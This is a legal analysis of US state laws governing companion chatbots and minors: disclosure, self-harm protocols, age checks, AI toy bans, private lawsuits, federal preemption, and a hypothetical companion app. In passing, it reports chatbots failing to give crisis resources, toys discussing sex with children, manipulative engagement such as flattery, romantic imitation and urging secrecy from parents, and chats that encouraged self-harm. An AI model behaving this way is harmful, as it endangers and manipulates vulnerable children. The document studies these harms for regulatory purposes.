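LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot in California law as an AI system that responds in a human-like way and can meet "a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across conversations. The law excludes customer service bots, tools used only for productivity, and video game characters that can't discuss subjects such as self-harm or sex. The test is what the chatbot can do. Because a teenager can confide in ChatGPT every night, the law may cover it even if OpenAI argues that it is mainly a study and work tool.

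New York's new law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in writing or sound. This avoids most of the argument over whether a product counts as a companion. Customer service and research tools are exempt only if they can't talk about anything else.

Both states' laws apply even if the company doesn't charge money. A volunteer who puts a free companion chatbot online might fall outside a statute limited to commerce, but would still be an operator under SB 243.

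### Disclosure

A chatbot that claims to be human may break the general ban on deception, but one that never says whether it is human is harder to challenge. SB 243 requires a clear notice whenever a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must always tell them they are talking to AI. It must also remind them at least every three hours and suggest a break. Some other states require hourly reminders for minors, according to MultiState.

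An investigator can check compliance with the three-hour reminder by leaving a conversation running, but the reminder may not do much for most children. OpenAI's usage figures suggest that few teenagers would ever chat long enough to see it. The heaviest users would see it, but many of them already know that the chatbot is software and are attached to it anyway.

### Self-harm

The self-harm duty is more valuable. Under SB 243, a company may not let its chatbot talk to users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish the details. New York's first AI companion law, published by Public.Law as *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, similarly requires "reasonable efforts" to detect and address such thoughts.

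Without these laws, a state that objects to a missing hotline message has to satisfy every part of the unfairness test. In California and New York, which have such laws, the state only has to show that there is no protocol.

A protocol that often fails is a harder case. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT often failed to name a hotline when reviewers thought a crisis resource was needed. A plaintiff could argue that a company with such a record isn't maintaining a protocol. The company would reply that it has one and that no filter catches everything.

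Adam's Law is more detailed. When a company decides that a child is in credible and imminent danger, the statute, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires it to either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. A company can therefore comply without alerting parents, although Lecher reports that the law will require an alert if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Once the company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable.

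Some children are afraid of their parents, so the duty to notify a linked parent doesn't apply if telling the parent could put the child in serious danger.

### Sexual and manipulative replies

The new laws add most here, because emotional harm alone rarely satisfies the federal unfairness test.

SB 243 is an exception. It only requires reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing a known minor sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to have sex. A romantic role-play that uses only words could involve neither.

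Washington's law restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors. IAPP notes that these include imitating a romantic partner and asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going. Adam's Law lists 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent with children. These include expressing romantic interest, claiming to have feelings, discouraging breaks, encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and telling a child to hide their use of it from parents. The list also includes flattering a child out of proportion to the context, which a court will have to judge case by case.

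The law also sets defaults that only a parent who has linked an account can change. Push notifications and most memory of earlier conversations are off, and a child can chat for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day.

New York's list is similar in places but much stricter in others. A company may not give a minor a chatbot with features that:

- suggest that it is human, alive or able to feel emotions
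- express personal opinions or make emotional appeals
- flatter the user
- use personal matters the user mentioned in an earlier session, or more than 12 hours ago
- encourage the user to keep secrets or avoid seeking help
- promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse
- produce or describe sexually explicit conduct

Most parents would support the last three. The first two could stop a chatbot from playing Abraham Lincoln for a history class, or from telling a 16-year-old which of two essay openings it prefers.

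New York's rule on memory could even be dangerous. Suppose a boy tells a chatbot on Monday that he wants to die, and on Tuesday he asks how many of his father's pills are safe to take. A well-designed chatbot would connect the two conversations. The rule appears to forbid that, because the first message is information about his mental health from an earlier session. California avoided this problem by exempting information needed for a child's safety from its limit on memory.

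The Business Council, which represents employers in New York, exaggerated when it argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the bill would "effectively ban minors" from tools they increasingly need. A company can still offer minors a plainer chatbot, though some may decide that shutting minors out is cheaper than building one.

Rules about what a chatbot may say could also be challenged on free speech grounds. California's requirement of reasonable measures should be easier to defend than New York's flat prohibition on opinions.

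### Age checks

SB 243 gives extra protections only to users the company *knows* are minors, and it doesn't require the company to find out. Like COPPA, it therefore gives companies a reason to avoid asking users their age.

New York has reversed that incentive. A company may offer the restricted features only if it has checked a user's age by an approved method and the user isn't a known minor. Offering them without a check is illegal even if the user is an adult. A company can't rely on a user's claim to be an adult, though it may accept a claim to be a minor. It must offer more than one way to check age, including one that doesn't depend on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the data immediately after the check, as LaCasse also reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

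Adam's Law lets companies either rely on age information from the phone's operating system or app store, or treat every user as a child. The first option spares users from showing identity documents to every chatbot company, but it depends on what someone entered when setting up the device, so a teenager with a parent's old phone could be mistaken for an adult.

### Testing and reporting

Under general law, a company that says nothing about safety has no clear duty to test.

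From July 2027, Adam's Law will require a company to assess a new or substantially modified chatbot's risks to children, including physical harm and severe psychological harm, before releasing it in California. The company will also have to take documented measures that reasonably reduce those risks. This documentation could be as useful to an investigator as the duty itself, because it will show what the company expected to go wrong.

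The first outside audits are not due until January 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. That exemption would cover a company the size of Character Technologies, which had the most troubling early record. The attorney general will receive a summary of each audit but can demand the full report only for cause.

Beginning on 1 July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they made. The numbers will need careful reading, because a company that reports 50,000 referrals might have a dangerous product, or it might just be better at noticing distress than a company that reports 500.

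California's protections may also have a gap. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors, including the three-hour reminder, and does not postpone the deletion. California laws usually take effect on 1 January, but most of the replacement duties start on 1 July. Read literally, the law would let a company drop the reminders for the first six months of 2027. The self-harm protocol would still apply during that time because it protects users of every age.

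### Private lawsuits

SB 243 lets anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" sue for legal fees and at least $1,000 per violation. Few lawyers would take a $1,000 case without the fees. *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, points to the potential for large damage claims.

Adam's Law gives families less than its supporters first wanted. Drafts summarised by CalMatters (2026) included punitive damages and a general duty to keep chatbots from posing an unreasonable risk of harm to minors, but the final law has neither. A child can recover only for actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress.

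New York's new law leaves enforcement to the attorney general. A family there would still have to use ordinary injury law.

### Toys

California's toy ban is simpler than any rule general law could produce. GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) reprints the statute, which forbids making or selling a toy that contains a companion chatbot. The ban covers physical products "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for play by children under 16. Labeling a talking bear "ages 16 to 18" will probably not exempt it, because the bear's design counts as well as its label.

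A toy that answers questions but forgets each conversation might still be legal, because the ban uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which includes being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. Toy makers could respond by removing memory, but a toy without memory could still tell a four-year-old where to find matches.

The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk* defends the four-year ban by pointing to toys that discussed sex in depth. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) objects that the ban would deny children potentially beneficial technology. A toy bear that reads to a blind child and remembers where they stopped could be illegal even if it behaves well. But small children can't judge what a toy tells them, their parents rarely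 hear it, and PIRG found toys still failing after a year of publicity. A temporary ban is easier to justify for toys than for teenagers' homework tools.

### Using old and new laws together

A state can combine the two kinds of law. Washington's legislature expressly made a violation of its chatbot law an unfair or deceptive act under the state's consumer protection statute. According to an analysis on Mondaq, this allows injured users to sue. The attorney general can use the same statute without separately proving that the practice was unfair.

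California gets a similar result less directly. SB 243 names no public enforcer, but public prosecutors have a good argument that they can enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law. That law bans *unlawful* business practices, and prosecutors have long used it to enforce other statutes, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Their argument is supported by the fact that SB 243 adds to a company's other legal duties and doesn't replace them. Adam's Law stops private plaintiffs, but not prosecutors, from enforcing its duties this way.

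The publication duties help states bring deception claims. Suppose a company's website says its chatbot gives a hotline number whenever a user mentions suicide, but tests show that it does so only half the time. A state can challenge that specific false statement about safety even if a court thinks the company's protocol was adequate. The duties also partly solve the problem of companies that make no safety promises, because California requires them to publish something. Company lawyers will try to keep what they publish vague, and Adam's Law makes that easier by asking only for a "high-level description" of child safety measures.

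Adam's Law will also require companies to preserve evidence. A company that has notified a parent of an imminent danger, or knows that a child seriously self-harmed after using its chatbot, must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years.

A detailed rule can weaken claims under general consumer protection law. If a state argues that a child in distress needs a reminder every 30 minutes, the company may reply that the legislature chose three hours. Florida's consumer protection statute exempts conduct that another law specifically permits, and California's courts apply a similar principle to unfairness claims. However, requiring a reminder every three hours isn't the same as permitting a company to do nothing else.

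### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress could replace many of these state laws, and President Trump has pressed for that since signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026) reports that the order told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

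The order didn't repeal any state law. A president can't do that alone, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued within days. The order directed White House advisers to leave child safety laws out of any preemption bill they proposed, but it didn't place the same limit on the task force.

The other federal efforts have also stopped short of a statute:

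- In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In June, a House draft proposed blocking state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).
- On 1 July, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on its proposed statement about accuracy. EPIC replied that the agency had no authority to preempt state law.

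Colorado's experience shows that legal pressure can weaken a state AI law without a court ruling. The state passed a broad AI Act in 2024, covering much more than chatbots. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and Colorado replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had decided whether the original was valid. EPIC complained that the new version removed many safety and testing requirements. A state might weaken its chatbot law in the same way, particularly if it can't afford years of litigation. For now, there is little enforcement to challenge under most of the chatbot laws, because nine of the first twelve, along with New York's new ban, don't take effect until 2027.

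The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would preserve protections for minors and laws that apply to businesses generally. Adam's Law might still cause a dispute, because it protects minors partly through risk assessments and audits. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January, which makes that version more likely to pass there.

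The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would instead add federal protections. It would ban companion chatbots for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. As introduced, it also provided for fines of up to $100,000. Levy wrote in late October 2026 that Congress was still doing little to regulate AI.

### Why general law is harder to override

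Bans on deceptive advertising applied to products like cereal and used cars long before ChatGPT, so they aren't "AI laws", and a court would need a good reason to think Congress meant to exempt one industry from them. The FRONTIER Act's exception for generally applicable law would remove most of the doubt. Courts have also read COPPA's preemption clause narrowly enough to allow state consumer claims.

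A federal AI law could preempt general consumer protection law too. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it barred states from enforcing laws "relating to" fares, routes or services. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that this stopped states from using their consumer protection statutes against misleading fare advertisements. If Congress used equally broad words about AI, without an exception for such statutes, the suits against OpenAI could be preempted. States should therefore care as much about the exceptions in a federal bill as about the preemption clause.

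The remedy a state requests may also weaken its position. An order requiring OpenAI to stop making a false claim is plainly consumer protection. If the order dictates how OpenAI must train every future model, the company will argue that the state is using consumer protection law to regulate AI development.

### Is existing law enough?

People who would rely on existing law can point out that at least eleven states have used it to sue chatbot companies over harm to young people, without waiting for a legislature to define a chatbot. The FTC has applied the same few words in Section 5 to children's in-app purchases, voice chat with strangers and secret phone monitoring. A legislature that had written detailed rules for those products would have had to write new ones for AI.

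General law is also less likely to ban something harmless. An enforcer has to identify a false statement or a real risk of injury. New York's legislators, however, banned chatbots from giving opinions to any minor without showing that opinions about things like essays hurt anyone. Complying with dozens of laws can also be expensive. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) describes "a complex and increasingly fragmented compliance landscape".

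These suits are slow, and most begin after children have been exposed to the product. None of the eleven states has yet won a judgment against a chatbot company. Before launching an app, a developer can't tell from Section 5 whether it needs a crisis message. SB 243 requires one. Adam Raine's parents, quoted by the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, said that companies had "unleashed" companion chatbots on children with inadequate protections. A duty that applies before release addresses that complaint directly, while a penalty imposed years later can only deter other companies.

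Dedicated rules can also treat competitors more equally. State suits have concentrated on OpenAI and Character.AI. A careful company also loses customers if a careless rival keeps children chatting longer. OpenAI has asked for rules that cover the whole industry, and Lecher reports that it supports Adam's Law. Its support doesn't prove the law is good for children, since a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford compliance staff more easily than a start-up. The revenue exemption for audits helps small companies but makes the treatment less equal.

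Another objection is that specific rules go out of date. Legislators can reduce that problem by letting an official update them. New York's attorney general, for example, can ban additional features that simulate companionship. Consumer groups want states to go further by adopting a model bill. According to Bloomberg Government, the bill would let attorneys general write safety rules and would define chatbots as products. That definition would settle an argument OpenAI has raised in injury suits. But it is also risky to let one elected official decide what a chatbot may say to a 17-year-old.

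The case for dedicated rules is strongest when a duty is cheap to meet and easy to check, such as having a crisis protocol. Requiring a protocol in advance is difficult under general law, and hardly anyone benefits when a product lacks one. The case is weaker for New York's ban on opinions. No list of duties could replace the ban on deception, because companies will keep making claims that no legislature thought to regulate.

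### The invented app under SB 243

Suppose the invented companion app's 60,000 young users live in California. SB 243 would change several parts of the case:

- **The self-harm claim becomes simpler.** If the company had no protocol for referring users to a crisis service, it broke the law by letting the chatbot talk to anyone. The state doesn't need clinicians to prove that injury was likely, although their evidence would still affect the penalty.
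- **Some families can sue.** The minors in the 30 chats that encouraged self-harm might each claim at least $1,000 if they can show an injury. At one violation each, that comes to only $30,000, plus legal fees. Most of the other users have no injury to claim for.
- **The attorney general needs a second statute.** By treating the missing protocol as an unlawful business practice, the state could seek up to $2,500 per violation. Counting each young user once gives a ceiling of $150 million, which no court would be likely to impose on so small a company.
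- **The advertisement looks worse.** SB 243 requires the company to tell users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. A company that posts that notice beside "safe for teens" has contradicted itself. If it left the notice out, it has broken the law in another way.

The missing age check remains a weak point because SB 243 gives extra protection only to users known to be minors. The company never asked anyone's age, so it might owe the three-hour reminders to few users beyond the 60 children whose ages its employees had read.

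If the same events happen after 1 July 2027, Adam's Law would require the company to get its users' ages from their devices or treat them all as children, with a one-hour limit on each session. The maximum penalty would depend on which children a violation "affected". If only the 30 children count, the maximum is $150,000 for one negligent violation each, or $450,000 if the violations were intentional. If running the chatbot without a crisis protocol affected all 60,000 children, the maximum for negligence alone is $300 million. The claim about the "safe for teens" advertisement would be the same under either law, or with no AI statute at all.
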